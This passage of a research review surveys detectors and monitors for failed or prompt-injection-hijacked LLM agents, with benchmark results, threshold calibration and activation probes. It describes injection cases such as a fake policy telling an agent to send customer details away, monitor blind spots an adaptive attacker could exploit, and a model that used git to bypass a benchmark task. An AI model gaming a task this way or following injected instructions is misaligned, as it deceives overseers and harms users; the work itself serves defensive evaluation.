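Reviewers also want to know where to look in a flagged run, and the step with the largest distance was often the wrong place. On three groups of runs by Llama agents, it matched the labelled step only 12%, 31% and 53% of the time. Always choosing the last step was right 96%, 67% and 88% of the time.

Picking the last step scored so well because of how the benchmark assigns labels. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failures and found that only 66 contained an action that made the goal unreachable. In the others, the agent stopped too early, and the benchmark by convention labels the point where it gave up. When they scored only the failures that contained such an action, the advantage of simple positional rules nearly disappeared. A high score for locating errors therefore means little unless it is higher than that of the best rule that ignores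 the content.

Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, trained a network on just 100 successful runs to reconstruct the sequence of an agent's activations. In a run assumed to have failed, the method flags the steps with the highest reconstruction error. They report that it located faulty steps better than prompted large language models did, and at least 200 times as fast.

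Like an autoencoder, this network receives the activations it has to reconstruct. If its internal state is large enough, it could copy any run by adding up the changes from step to step, so it is also at risk of convergence collapse.

### Training on plans for the wrong task

One way to make the loss more relevant is to add something that resembles the target deviation. Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, does this by showing the detector good plans paired with the wrong tasks. One part of the network turns the user's task into a list of 128 numbers. Another part reads the agent's steps in order, turns them into a list of the same length, and tries to reconstruct the steps from it. The loss is

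loss = contrastive loss + 0.5 × reconstruction loss

contrastive loss = average of max(0, distance from the task to its own plan − distance from the task to another task's plan + 1)

The contrastive loss reaches zero when every task is at least one unit closer to its own plan than to the others. The other plans act as pseudo-anomalies, and they don't have to be collected separately because they are already in the training data. Reconstruction instead covers steps that don't belong together in any plan.

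Advani trained the network on 5,752 good plans. For validation and testing, GPT-5 corrupted a copy of each good plan by inserting one to three wrong steps. The results are F1 scores, which are high only if both precision and the true-positive rate are high. On a balanced validation set, F1 was 0.75 with reconstruction loss alone, 0.82 with contrastive loss alone and 0.92 with both. On the test plans it was also 0.92, compared with at most 0.69 for one-class detectors that average the steps together. The best language model used as a judge reached 0.95 but took about 600 milliseconds per plan, compared with 32 for the network.

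Advani also chose the threshold using plans that GPT-5 had corrupted in the same way, so both the threshold and the test results depend on artificial deviations. The corruption also makes plans longer. In one example, a four-step plan grows to six steps. None of the competing detectors counts steps, so it is unclear from the comparison how much of the performance comes from plan length.

The detector also flagged 86% of 3,802 anomalous runs from a security benchmark and 92% of 184 failure logs from systems with several agents. These results are better evidence that it can catch deviations GPT-5 did not write. But neither collection contained normal runs, so a detector that flagged everything unfamiliar would have scored 100%. On the balanced test plans, a precision of 0.94 and a true-positive rate of 0.91 imply a false-positive rate of about 6%. If only 1% of real plans were anomalous and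 the true-positive and false-positive rates stayed the same, about 14% of its alarms would be correct.

### Training on damaged runs

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, go further and turn the problem into supervised classification. They start with successful runs from 13 kinds of task, including mathematics, coding and web navigation, and damage one step in each. The damage takes one of three forms:

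- The agent reasons wrongly or calls a tool incorrectly, and the task fails.
- The agent completes the task but goes round in a loop or takes a pointless detour.
- The agent carries on after the task is finished or has become impossible.

A language model then writes the rest of the run as if the damaged step had happened. Because the researchers know which step they damaged, they get labels without paying people to read the runs. When people checked 500 examples, they agreed with the labeled anomaly type in 96.2% of cases and the labeled location in 94.5%.

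Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the damaged runs and their originals, about 63,000 in all, holding out a tenth of each task's examples for testing. The model takes a run as input and outputs a verdict, along with the faulty step if there is one. Training again minimizes next-token loss, but over the tokens of the verdict rather than those of the run, so a lower loss means better predictions of which runs are anomalous, at least for anomalies made in this way.

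On held-out runs, TrajAD's average F1 over normal and anomalous cases was 0.818, compared with 0.704 for the same model before fine-tuning. The improvement was much larger for locating the damaged step. TrajAD identified the right step and roughly reproduced its content 53.8% of the time, while the best untrained model did so 9.1% of the time.

The researchers then trained the model without any tasks in which an agent acts in a simulated physical environment, and tested it on those tasks. Compared with training that included such tasks, F1 fell only from 0.838 to 0.831, but success at locating the error fell from 52.5% to 38.3%. So the model can recognise familiar kinds of damage in an unfamiliar domain, but the experiment doesn't test whether it can recognise a new kind of damage.

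The way the examples were made may also give the classifier an unintended clue. In a normal example, the whole run comes from the original dataset, while in a damaged one, another language model writes everything after the damaged step. The classifier could learn to detect this change of writer, which happens exactly where the labelled error is. Naagarajan and Streif's experiment with two simulated customers suggests that differences between writers can strongly affect a text monitor. Real failures would lack this clue and would be much rarer than in Liu and colleagues' data, where the failure rate is 50%.

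### What people find in unusual runs

*Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes the contents of the least likely runs in a study of code-security agents. The report comes from Rival, the company that makes the Taxi software for analysing agent logs.

Four agents, each based on a different language model, judged whether the same 2,737 warnings from a program that scans code for security flaws were real. This produced 10,515 runs with 87,140 steps. Dar sorted the steps into kinds of behaviour, such as reading the flagged code or looking for protections, and measured how often each kind followed another. A run is unlikely if it contains many rare transitions. The method is much like a next-token model with a vocabulary of a few dozen behaviours.

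Most of the least likely runs were unusual but legitimate work, not failures. The agents read test files, templates and configuration files, and in most of these runs they correctly dismissed the warning because the code was not used in the live product.

The actual mistakes looked more ordinary. All four agents gave the wrong answer on 574 warnings, when about 120 would be expected if their errors were independent. Nearly half of the 574 came from one repository whose labels may be wrong, but without it the figures are 309 and about 65. When two agents reached opposite verdicts on the same warning, their behaviour was almost as similar as when they agreed. In one case, two agents read the same three files in the same order, but one called the warning real and the other dismissed it, so a detector that sees only the sequence of behaviours can't tell which was wrong.

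Some unusual groups of runs did lead to useful discoveries. Runs that reached the 20-step limit contained two to three times the usual share of searches for a name's definition in the code, which suggested a problem with the search tool. Dar also reports five problems that Taxi users found in their own logs, including an expired credential and an agent that investigated things outside its scope. They noticed these problems because similar steps recurred across many runs. A detector trained on those logs could have learned to treat the faults as normal.

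This evidence helps us understand what unusual runs look like, but it doesn't let us estimate how many failures a detector would catch. Dar checked several of the patterns against alternative explanations, such as differences in how many warnings were real, but did not report a detection rate for the unlikely runs, and the five cases from users are anecdotes.

### Leaving the judgement to a person

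If unusual behaviour is often harmless, a tool can present it without calling it misbehaviour. *Hodoscope* (2026) describes a system that groups an agent's actions and ranks candidates for a person to examine, but never predicts whether an action is bad. The developer doesn't need to specify in advance what to look for.

The researchers therefore measure success by rank-to-first-hit, the number of actions a reviewer has to examine to find a confirmed problem. If 10 of 10,000 actions are bad and the reviewer reads them in random order, the first bad one turns up after about 909 actions on average. A tool that ranks the first bad action twelfth saves nearly all of that work. But this measure doesn't depend on anything after the first hit, so a tool could score well while leaving the other nine bad actions at the bottom of the list.

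Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) give an example in *Hodoscope*, the post that introduced their tool of the same name. They compared how often different AI models took each kind of action on a benchmark. MiniMax M2.5 stood out because of a group of operations with git, a program that tracks versions of code. They looked more closely and found that the model was using git to bypass the task. Its score fell significantly after they closed the loophole, which confirmed that the loophole had inflated the score.

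Comparing models works well when one has found a trick that the others have not. It would be less useful for the shared mistakes in Dar's study, because behaviour common to every model doesn't stand out. The choice of comparison group therefore determines which deviations the reviewer can discover.

### Testing against earlier incidents

After people discover a failure, they can write a check for it. Taxi lets developers define a check and list past runs that are known failures. Before applying the check to new runs, Taxi verifies that the check still classifies every listed run as a failure. If the check misses one, Taxi reports an error in the check instead of a pass.

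OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways the company's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access and used what it learned from the failures to build new evaluations and add monitoring of whole action sequences, among other changes. It then restored limited access.

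Replaying past incidents is a good way to test whether a monitor would catch them again. But developers who know the incidents can design the monitor around them, so its true-positive rate on them may overstate how well it will detect new ones. The test also needs ordinary runs, because a monitor that flagged every run would catch every past incident.

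## Detecting hijacked agents when attacks are rare and tools are new

A hijacked agent is a more specific target for a detector than an unusual or failed run. Researchers can also produce hijackings on purpose by planting instructions in material that an agent reads while it works, a method called indirect prompt injection. Benchmarks therefore contain thousands of labelled hijackings that developers can use to train supervised classifiers. It is still uncertain whether good benchmark results carry over to real sessions, where attacks are rarer and agents use other tools.

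Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven earlier evaluations of monitors for agents, including those of Trajectory Guard and TrajAD. Attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. None of the evaluations varied that share, and six did not test on data from a second benchmark or source. Only one considered attackers who adapt to the detector. The researchers found the evaluations through targeted searches rather than a systematic review, so they may have missed some. They then ran the missing tests on their own set of detectors and on AlignmentCheck, a released monitor that uses a language model to judge whether each action serves the user's request.

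### Two benchmarks and a fixed threshold

*AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) presents a synthetic benchmark of 12,536 records of agents working in email, banking, web browsing, coding and medicine. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the records, and in 5,536 of them an attacker hijacks the agent. In one of these, a user who wants to apply for a loan asks about the fees. The fee lookup also returns a fake policy with an instruction to send the customer's details to an outside address, and the agent registers that address as a payment recipient.

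The other records are 4,000 ordinary sessions, 1,500 failed attacks and 1,500 "hard negatives", which are ordinary sessions that look suspicious. In one hard negative, an email asks the reader to forward a document to an audit address, but the address belongs to the user's own company.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests real language models in simulated workplaces, banks, travel agencies and Slack channels. It pairs 97 user tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases. For example, a user asks how many appointments they have today, while an attacker wants the agent to send the attacker a security code. A program then checks the simulated mailboxes and accounts to see whether the attack succeeded. The designers did not use a language model as the judge because the injected text might fool it too. Abbasi and colleagues took recorded runs by five language models,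 which gave them 2,294 hijacked sessions and 392 ordinary ones.

They trained five kinds of detector on labelled sessions:

- The *behaviour* detector is a logistic regression, the same kind of classifier as a linear probe. It uses ten features, such as the number of steps and the length of tool outputs, but no tool names.
- The *behaviour-and-tools* detector also counts how often the agent called each tool.
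- The *sequence* detector is a small neural network that reads the tool names in order, along with the ten behavioural features.
- The *step-embedding* detector converts the text of each step into a list of numbers and reads the steps in order. It copies the design of a detector that Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026), in *DriftNet*, built for AgentDrift, where it had an F1 score of 0.983.
- The *word* detector is a logistic regression on all the words and word pairs in the session, including the injected text.

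AlignmentCheck needs no training. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) developed it at Meta as part of LlamaFirewall, a set of security tools. Abbasi and colleagues ran AlignmentCheck's released prompt on Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

The trained detectors used the thresholds that had flagged 80% of their training attacks, and AlignmentCheck used its built-in rule, so no threshold was tuned on test data. Tuning on the test set would have hidden how much error rates change on new data. Even on AgentDrift's standard test set, the sequence detector caught only 68% of attacks instead of the intended 80%.

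### When 2% of sessions are attacks

AgentDrift's test set is about half attacks, but the researchers calculated the precision each detector would have if attacks made up 2% of sessions.

| Detector | AUROC | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 0.054 |
| Behaviour and tools | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 0.076 |
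| Sequence | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 0.238 |
| Words | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | at least 0.77 |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 0.073 |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 0.054 |

Among 1,000 sessions, 20 of them attacks, the behaviour-and-tools detector would flag about 15 attacks and 188 ordinary sessions, or about 12 false alarms for each attack caught. The word detector and the step-embedding detector, which has an AUROC of 0.998, look far better, but much of their success comes from how AgentDrift was made.

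Precision also depends on which ordinary sessions are in the test. The behaviour-and-tools detector flagged 11.8% of plain ordinary sessions and 38.7% of hard negatives. At 2% prevalence, its precision would be 0.117 if all the ordinary sessions were plain and 0.039 if all were hard negatives. The figure of 0.076 is for a mixture with 27% hard negatives. The owner of a real agent may not know how many legitimate requests look like attacks, so the precision is uncertain by a factor of three even with an accurate estimate of prevalence.

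A single threshold shows only part of a detector's performance, so the researchers also calculated average precision at each prevalence:

average precision = sum, from the strictest threshold to the loosest, of (increase in true-positive rate × precision at that prevalence)

For the behaviour-and-tools detector, this was 0.523 at 10% prevalence, 0.232 at 2% and 0.156 at 1%. Random scores would give about 0.022 at 2%. The calculation uses every attack in the test set. In an earlier version of the study, the researchers discarded attacks until only 2% of sessions were hijacked, which made the confidence interval about two and a half times as wide.

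AUROC can be misleading even for choosing between two versions of the same monitor. LlamaFirewall includes PromptGuard, a small classifier that looks for jailbreak phrases in text. On a private English-language test, Chennabasappa and colleagues measured a higher AUROC for the first version (0.987) than for the larger model in the second (0.980). But at a false-positive rate of 1%, the first version caught 21.2% of attacks and the second caught 97.5%.

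### Tools that were absent from training

Companies often connect their agents to new tools. Abbasi and colleagues define tool coverage as the share of tool calls in the test data that use a tool found in the ordinary training sessions. To lower coverage without changing anything else, they hid the names of randomly chosen tools during testing, so the detectors treated those tools as unknown.

| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tools known | False-positive rate, all known | False-positive rate, none known |
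|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28.4% | 28.4% |
| Behaviour and tools | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19.2% | 65.7% |
| Sequence | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 73.7% |

The sequence detector was the best of the three with familiar tools and the worst with unfamiliar ones. The ranking changed gradually as coverage fell, with the sequence detector losing its lead over the behaviour-and-tools detector between 78% and 48% coverage. At 48%, the behaviour-and-tools detector had an AUROC of 0.825, about the same as the behaviour detector, and below that it was worse. A developer who tested only with familiar tools would therefore choose the wrong detector for an agent that mostly uses new ones.

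The cause is that when every tool is new, all the tool counts are zero, which never happened in training. The behaviour-and-tools detector subtracts each tool's average count in training and divides by the standard deviation, so a count of zero can still affect the score. Suppose agents in training called a calendar tool 0.5 times per session on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the detector gave it a weight of −0.4 because calendar calls were a sign of ordinary work. A count of zero becomes −1, which adds 0.4 to the score of every session that uses only new tools.

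In tests on unfamiliar domains, the total over all tools raised the log-odds of an attack by 1.65 to 1.90, which multiplies the odds by about five to seven. This increase was the same for every session, so it caused false alarms but did not affect the ranking. The ranking got worse because it now depended only on the behavioural weights, which the detector had learned to use alongside the tool counts.

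The sequence detector has a special input for unknown tools, but none of its training sessions contained an unknown tool. The network's response to that input therefore depended on how training happened to set its other weights. In unfamiliar domains, the tool inputs made the average log-odds for ordinary sessions 6.5 higher than for ordinary training sessions.

The remedy is dropout, or hiding some tools during training as well. For the behaviour-and-tools detector, the researchers added a second copy of the training data with every tool count set to zero. For the sequence detector, they replaced each tool name with the unknown input 20% of the time. This raised the sequence detector's AUROC from 0.674 to 0.794 when none of the tools were known, and kept its false-positive rate between 5% and 7% at every level of coverage. It did not lower AUROC with familiar tools, which was 0.943.

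But dropout didn't make tool names useful when all the tools were new. The researchers also trained detectors on four of AgentDrift's domains and tested them on the fifth, which has entirely different tools. Even with dropout, the sequence detector had a lower AUROC than the behaviour detector in all five domains. If an agent will mostly use new tools, it may be better to leave tool names out.

These tests are extreme because no two AgentDrift domains share a tool. When the researchers held out one AgentDojo environment at a time, the behaviour-and-tools detector did not consistently perform worse than the behaviour detector. The evidence for the mechanism is therefore stronger than the evidence that rankings will reverse at 50% coverage elsewhere.

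Thresholds also failed for the step-embedding detector, which has no untrained input because it converts a new tool's name into numbers in the same way as any other text. Its AUROC stayed above 0.90 in every unfamiliar domain because attacks still mostly scored higher than ordinary sessions. But the scores of all sessions had shifted, so its false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to 10.6% on web tasks and its true-positive rate fell to 34.5% in banking.

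An operator can use unlabelled local sessions to reset the threshold and restore the old alarm rate. With 200 such sessions, the behaviour-and-tools detector's false-positive rate fell from 50–72% to 22–31%. However, resetting the threshold doesn't make a detector better at ranking attacks above normal sessions. When the sequence detector's threshold was reset the same way, with attacks making up 2% of sessions, it caught only 12–27% of the attacks.

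### Scores that random splits inflate

Test sets usually consist of randomly chosen sessions, which can hide the problem of unfamiliar tools. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) compared random splits with splits that put all sessions of a task in either the training set or the test set. The data came from RAS-Eval, a benchmark with 80 tasks.

With features such as tool names and response lengths, the detector had an AUROC of 0.898 on the random split but 0.640 on unfamiliar tasks. Different tasks use different tools, so the detector could do well on the random split by recognising tasks it had already seen. With features based on the text of the calls and responses, the AUROC fell less, from 0.992 to 0.891.

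Even the lower scores may be too high, because the attacked sessions in RAS-Eval all come from one language model, while the ordinary ones come from eight. A detector could use differences between models to tell the two kinds of session apart, and keeping tasks separate wouldn't prevent that.

By contrast, Abbasi and colleagues found no clear loss on unfamiliar tasks in AgentDrift. All tasks in an AgentDrift domain share the same tools, so splitting the data by task left tool coverage at 100%. A task-based split is therefore a weak test of new tools unless it also changes which tools appear.

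AgentDrift has another kind of overlap. Each record includes a fictional user with an employer and contacts, and in four of the five domains most of these users appear in only one category of session. Pinjari and Saint-Germain looked up each test user in the training data and predicted the user's most frequent category there. This identified hijacked sessions with 86.1% accuracy, compared with 55.8% for always guessing the most common answer. When Abbasi and colleagues used different users for training and testing, however, their detectors' AUROC did not measurably fall, so these detectors could separate the sessions without the leak.

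Detectors that classify prompts rather than agent sessions have similar problems. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combined 18 collections of prompts, most of which were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a classifier could often label a prompt correctly by recognising which collection it came from. Ordinary cross-validation overstated AUROC by 8.0 to 16.5 points compared with testing on a collection left out of training. Results on AgentDojo need the same caution because, according to *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), developers of newer injection detectors often report results on their own test sets or on ones derived from AgentDojo.

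### From one benchmark to the other

Abbasi and colleagues then trained detectors on AgentDrift and tested them on AgentDojo. As a control, they trained each kind of detector on AgentDojo and tested it on different user tasks from the same benchmark.

| Detector | AUROC on AgentDojo, trained on AgentDrift | AUROC on AgentDojo, trained on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Behaviour and tools | 0.473 | 0.797 |
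| Sequence | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Step embeddings | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Words | 0.520 | 0.996 |

None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on AgentDojo. At its original threshold, the behaviour-and-tools detector flagged 22.4% of ordinary AgentDojo sessions and 22.5% of hijacked ones. A control that trained the detectors on AgentDojo data helps show whether they had failed to transfer or their features were useless on AgentDojo. The step-embedding and word detectors clearly detected hijackings in the control, so the versions trained on AgentDrift had failed to transfer. The behaviour detector's result is harder to interpret because its features were weak even in the control.

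Unfamiliar tools explain at most part of the failure. Only 7 of AgentDojo's 67 tools also appear in AgentDrift, but the behaviour and word detectors don't depend on a fixed list of tools, and they failed too.

Another possible reason is that the wording in each benchmark reveals a session's category. Pinjari and Saint-Germain gave the generator different instructions and a different worked example for each category, and each category ended up with its own characteristic wording. For instance, "2026" appears in 74% of ordinary training sessions and 85% of failed attacks, but in 5% of hijackings and no hard negatives. Removing all the digits barely changed the word detector's AUROC, because many other words also indicated the category.

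Pinjari and Saint-Germain had tested for such shortcuts by training a logistic regression on six simple features, including suspicious keywords and recipients outside the user's organisation. It caught only 55.4% of hijackings, and they concluded that keywords could not solve the benchmark. But they had chosen keywords a person would find suspicious. The word detector could use every word, including ones with no connection to attacks, and it separated the classes almost perfectly.

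AgentDojo has an even simpler shortcut. Five fixed phrases from its attack templates occur in 99.6% of hijacked sessions and in none of the ordinary ones, so searching for them gives an AUROC of 0.998. They also occur in 94.7% of failed attacks, so the search mostly detects hijacking attempts, whether or not they succeed.

The behaviour detector relied partly on the length of tool outputs, which differed between attacked and ordinary AgentDrift sessions. In AgentDojo, the difference was reversed. An attacker can also influence this length, since the injected text is part of a tool output.

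### A monitor that transfers but raises too many alarms

AlignmentCheck was not trained on either benchmark. Its AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.930 with Llama and 0.934 with Claude. It doesn't read tool outputs, so it can't search for the attack phrases. But it depends on informative tool names, and hiding them on AgentDrift lowered its AUROC with Llama from 0.856 to 0.765.

The monitor's success suggests that hijackings in AgentDojo are probably not too hard to recognise. But it may overstate how well the monitor works on unfamiliar agents, because Meta had already evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo and may have refined it with that benchmark in mind.

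With Llama, AlignmentCheck flagged 90.0% of hijacked AgentDojo sessions and 17.3% of ordinary ones, so at 2% prevalence its precision would be only 0.096. With Claude, it flagged 88.3% of hijacked sessions and 3.8% of ordinary ones, which would give a precision of 0.320 at the same prevalence. The 95% confidence interval for that precision is wide, from 0.203 to 0.591, because the estimate rests on only about 15 false positives in 392 ordinary sessions. Claude sometimes refused to judge a step, and the released rule counts unreadable answers, including these refusals, as flags. Leaving out the refusals reduces the false-positive rate to 2.8%.

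The better result on AgentDojo did not carry over to AgentDrift, where AlignmentCheck with Claude flagged 31.3% of ordinary sessions. A developer who chooses the underlying language model based on one benchmark therefore can't assume that the false-positive rate will be similar elsewhere.

Judging actions did help distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. AlignmentCheck flagged 21.2% of failed AgentDojo attacks with Llama and 6.3% with Claude, while a word detector trained on AgentDojo flagged 30.8%.

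Language models that do read the tool outputs can also mistake suspicious wording for an attack. When Pinjari and Saint-Germain asked the model that generated AgentDrift to check the dataset's records, it rejected 1,494 of the 1,500 hard negatives, typically because they contained suspicious content.

### Recommendations and untested conditions

Abbasi and colleagues make seven recommendations for evaluating detectors of this kind:

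1. Report AUROC together with average precision and precision at a fixed threshold, for stated prevalences such as 1% to 10%. Calculate confidence intervals from the whole test set.
2. State which ordinary cases lie behind every precision figure. Give the false-positive rate for each kind of ordinary case and the true-positive rate for each pattern of attack.
3. Report tool coverage for every split, and include a split in which many of the tools are new.
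4. Set thresholds without using test data, and report how they perform on each test set. If the agent may use new tools, train with dropout on the tool inputs.
5. Include a simple detector based on words to show how easily surface text separates the classes. Test any cue that an attacker controls by changing it.
6. Whenever a detector is tested on a second benchmark, also train one on that benchmark as a control. Report the results for each kind of detector and each set of sessions, and state how failed attacks are labelled.
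7. Test released monitors and monitors that need no training in the same way, including their built-in decision rules at a stated prevalence.

Counting failed attacks as ordinary sessions can change a result substantially. Adding AgentDojo's failed attacks to the ordinary sessions raised the transferred behaviour-and-tools detector's AUROC from 0.473 to 0.626. The detector itself had not changed. The AUROC rose because the detector tended to give failed attacks lower scores than ordinary sessions.

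Other features of the AgentDojo recordings could also have affected the results. GPT-4o produced 81.3% of the hijacked sessions, so a detector trained on these recordings might partly learn to recognise GPT-4o instead of hijacking. However, the transfer results hardly changed when the sessions were reweighted so that the hijacked ones had the same mix of models as the ordinary ones. In 101 sessions, the attacker's only goal was to stop the agent from finishing its task. AgentDojo labels these sessions as hijacked whenever the task is incomplete, even though an agent can fail for other reasons.

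The study tested transfer in only one direction between one pair of benchmarks. Because the benchmarks differ in their tools, tasks, attacks and definitions of success, the results don't show which difference caused the trained detectors to fail. AgentDrift is synthetic, and nobody has shown that results on it carry over to real traffic. Most of the analyses repeated earlier ones, so the researchers already knew roughly what the results would be, although they registered their plan for AlignmentCheck before running it.

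None of the attackers in these tests adapted to the detector. An attacker who knew that a monitor compared actions with the user's request could choose a goal that resembled the request, such as changing the recipient of a payment the user had asked for. AlignmentCheck's true-positive rate of 90.0% on AgentDojo doesn't measure how often it would catch such an attack.

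## Turning activation probe scores into alarms

Probes that read a model's activations take very little compute to run and often have an AUROC above 0.9. To turn their scores into alarms, an operator has to choose a threshold with a false-positive rate that reviewers and users can tolerate. At that rate, even a probe with a high AUROC may catch few of the cases it is meant to detect.

### Training a probe

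Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe how Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They labelled prompts as attacks or harmless, ran each one through the model and saved the activations at a middle layer, which gives one list of numbers per token. The simplest is a linear probe, like those used on unsafe requests, with learned weights and a constant *b*:

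score of a prompt = average over tokens of (weighted sum of the token's activations) + *b*

probability of an attack = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−score))

loss = average of −log(probability given to the correct label)

Training changes only the probe's weights and *b*, not the monitored model. The loss has no term for the threshold, so a probe can lower its loss by becoming more confident about cases it already classifies correctly, while still raising false alarms on the same few ordinary cases.

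Anthropic changed the loss to bring it closer to how its probe works in use, as Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The probe scores a response while the model is writing it, but each training label covers a whole exchange. If two exchanges start with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful, an ordinary loss at every token pushes the probe to give that paragraph a 50% chance of harm. Anthropic therefore averages the score over 16 tokens and weights each token's loss:

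weight of a token ∝ exp(averaged score at that token)

Tokens that the probe scores as harmless now carry little weight, while a confident mistake in a harmless exchange is penalized heavily. This matches actual use, where a single alarm stops the response. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of a set of ordinary conversations, the probe with both changes missed fewer attacks than probes with one change or neither.

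### Two probes with the same AUROC

Suppose one probe scores 80% of target deviations above every ordinary case and can't distinguish the rest from ordinary cases. Its AUROC is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.9. A second probe scores every deviation above 90% of ordinary cases but below the other 10%, so its AUROC is also 0.9. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the first probe catches 81% of deviations and the second catches none.

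*PSA* borrows this point from privacy research. An attack that reveals with certainty a secret about one person in a thousand is a serious threat, while one that does slightly better than chance on everyone is not, even if both have the same AUROC.

### Three levels of claim

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, audited probes in four settings and distinguished three claims that a developer might make about them:

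1. The information is present in the activations. The evidence is that a probe ranks new cases well.
2. The probe adds to what the text shows. A monitor that uses it must outperform one that reads only the text available at the same moment, by more than chance would explain.
3. The probe supports a working alarm. A threshold fixed in advance must keep false alarms within a stated limit on new data and still catch enough deviations.

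Even if the second claim is true, an ideal monitor with the same text and a copy of the model could recover any information the probe uses, because the model computes its activations from that text. In practice, a probe may find the information more easily than a text classifier does, so how impressive its advantage is depends on how good the text classifier is.

The four settings have different targets:

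- In Models Under Pressure, the monitor judges whether a user's request involves high stakes.
- In a dataset called LASR, it predicts whether a small Llama model will refuse a request, before the model writes anything.
- In AgentDojo, it predicts whether an agent that has just read an injected instruction will carry out the attacker's goal.
- In ST-WebAgentBench, it predicts whether an agent using a customer-management website will fail its task.

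The text monitor uses only words and phrases for high-stakes requests, but also uses forecasts from a larger language model in the other settings. Gao set thresholds on separate ordinary cases, aiming for 95% confidence that the false-positive rate would stay below 5% or 10%.

| Target | Monitor | AUROC | Caught at 5% setting | False alarms at 5% setting | Caught at 10% setting | False alarms at 10% setting |
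|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes | Text | 0.940 | 37.8% | 0.3% | 66.6% | 5.0% |
| High stakes | Text and probe | 0.957 | 64.2% | 0.7% | 74.2% | 2.3% |
| Refusal | Text | 0.899 | 61.3% | 4.7% | 74.1% | 11.8% |
| Refusal | Text and probe | 0.935 | 71.9% | 2.4% | 78.2% | 9.1% |
| Hijacking | Text | 0.786 | 5.3% | 2.7% | 57.9% | 20.0% |
| Hijacking | Probe | 0.803 | 5.3% | 0% | 52.6% | 18.7% |
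| Hijacking | Text and probe | 0.799 | 2.6% | 0% | 57.9% | 20.0% |
| Failed web task | Probe | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

### Real gains in two settings

The combined monitor had an AUROC of 0.957 but caught only 64% of high-stakes requests at the setting meant to allow 5% false alarms. This is partly because the threshold, which Gao set using only 69 ordinary cases, was much stricter than necessary and produced false alarms on just 0.7% of test cases. The 10% setting caught 74% with 2.3% false alarms, so a threshold that produced exactly 5% false alarms would have caught at least 74%.

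For refusals, Gao had 372 ordinary cases, but the combined monitor still caught only 72% of the refusals. Dropping the 95% confidence requirement raised the probe's own detection rate at the 5% setting only from 72% to 75%. The main problem is that some requests the model will refuse look much like requests it will answer.

Adding the probe nevertheless helped. At the 5% setting, it raised detection by 26 percentage points for high stakes (95% confidence interval 15 to 43) and by 11 points for refusals (8 to 14). At the 10% setting, the gains were 8 points for high stakes (−2 to 22) and 4 points for refusals (1 to 7). The large gain for high stakes may partly reflect a weak text monitor. About a fifth of the refusal requests in the test also appeared in the official training data, but the probe added 8 points at the 5% setting on the remaining 762 requests.

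### Thresholds that failed on new tasks

The hijacking test ran each case ten times to simulate a system that might retry a task. A case counts as a false alarm if any safe attempt triggers an alarm, and as a detection if any unsafe attempt does. Some cases include both safe and unsafe attempts, so they count toward both rates.

Gao also tested a probe that averages activations over the whole request instead of reading only the last token. It had an AUROC of 0.922 across individual attempts. Of the 38 cases that included a hijacking, it caught none at the 5% setting and four at the 10% setting. These results are less directly comparable because the AUROC is measured over attempts and the detection rates over cases, but an operator who saw only the AUROC would not have expected the probe to miss every case at the 5% setting.

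At the 10% setting, the main monitors instead raised too many false alarms. The probe raised them in 14 of 75 cases (18.7%), and the text and combined monitors each did so in 15 (20.0%). If the test cases had come from the same distribution as the calibration cases used to set the threshold, the probe would have had only about a 0.2% chance of raising 14 or more false alarms. The calibration and test cases contained different user tasks, so adding more cases from the original calibration tasks would probably not have solved the problem.

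At the 5% setting, every detection came from one environment, the simulated Slack workspace. The text monitor's two false alarms also occurred there, so its false-positive rate was 14% in Slack but less than 3% overall.

### From steps to sessions

When one flagged step is enough to flag a session, false alarms accumulate. With a 5% false-positive rate per step and independent steps, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten steps is

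1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

Over 20 steps it is 64%. Keeping the rate for a ten-step session at 5% would require a rate of about 0.5% per step.

Steps in a real session are rarely independent. If 5% of sessions trigger an alarm at each of ten steps, the share of sessions with at least one alarm could be 5%, if the same sessions trigger it every time, or as high as 50%, if no session triggers more than one. The rate per step therefore doesn't determine the rate per session, however many steps are measured. A developer can instead set the threshold using the highest score from each ordinary session.

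The choice of unit can greatly change the results. Gao recalculated the hijacking results with one attempt per case instead of ten, and set new thresholds. The text monitor then caught 5 of 14 hijackings at the 5% setting, compared with 2 of 38 cases before. These numbers are too small to measure either rate precisely, but they show that results for a system that retries tasks may not apply to one that doesn't.

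### The minimum number of ordinary cases

Setting the threshold on sessions leaves fewer independent cases, because 600 steps from 60 sessions count as only 60. With *m* ordinary cases, the strictest threshold the data can support is the highest score among them. Its true false-positive rate exceeds 5% only if none of the *m* cases came from the top 5% of ordinary scores. The chance of that is 0.95 multiplied by itself *m* times, so 95% confidence requires

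0.95^*m* ≤ 0.05

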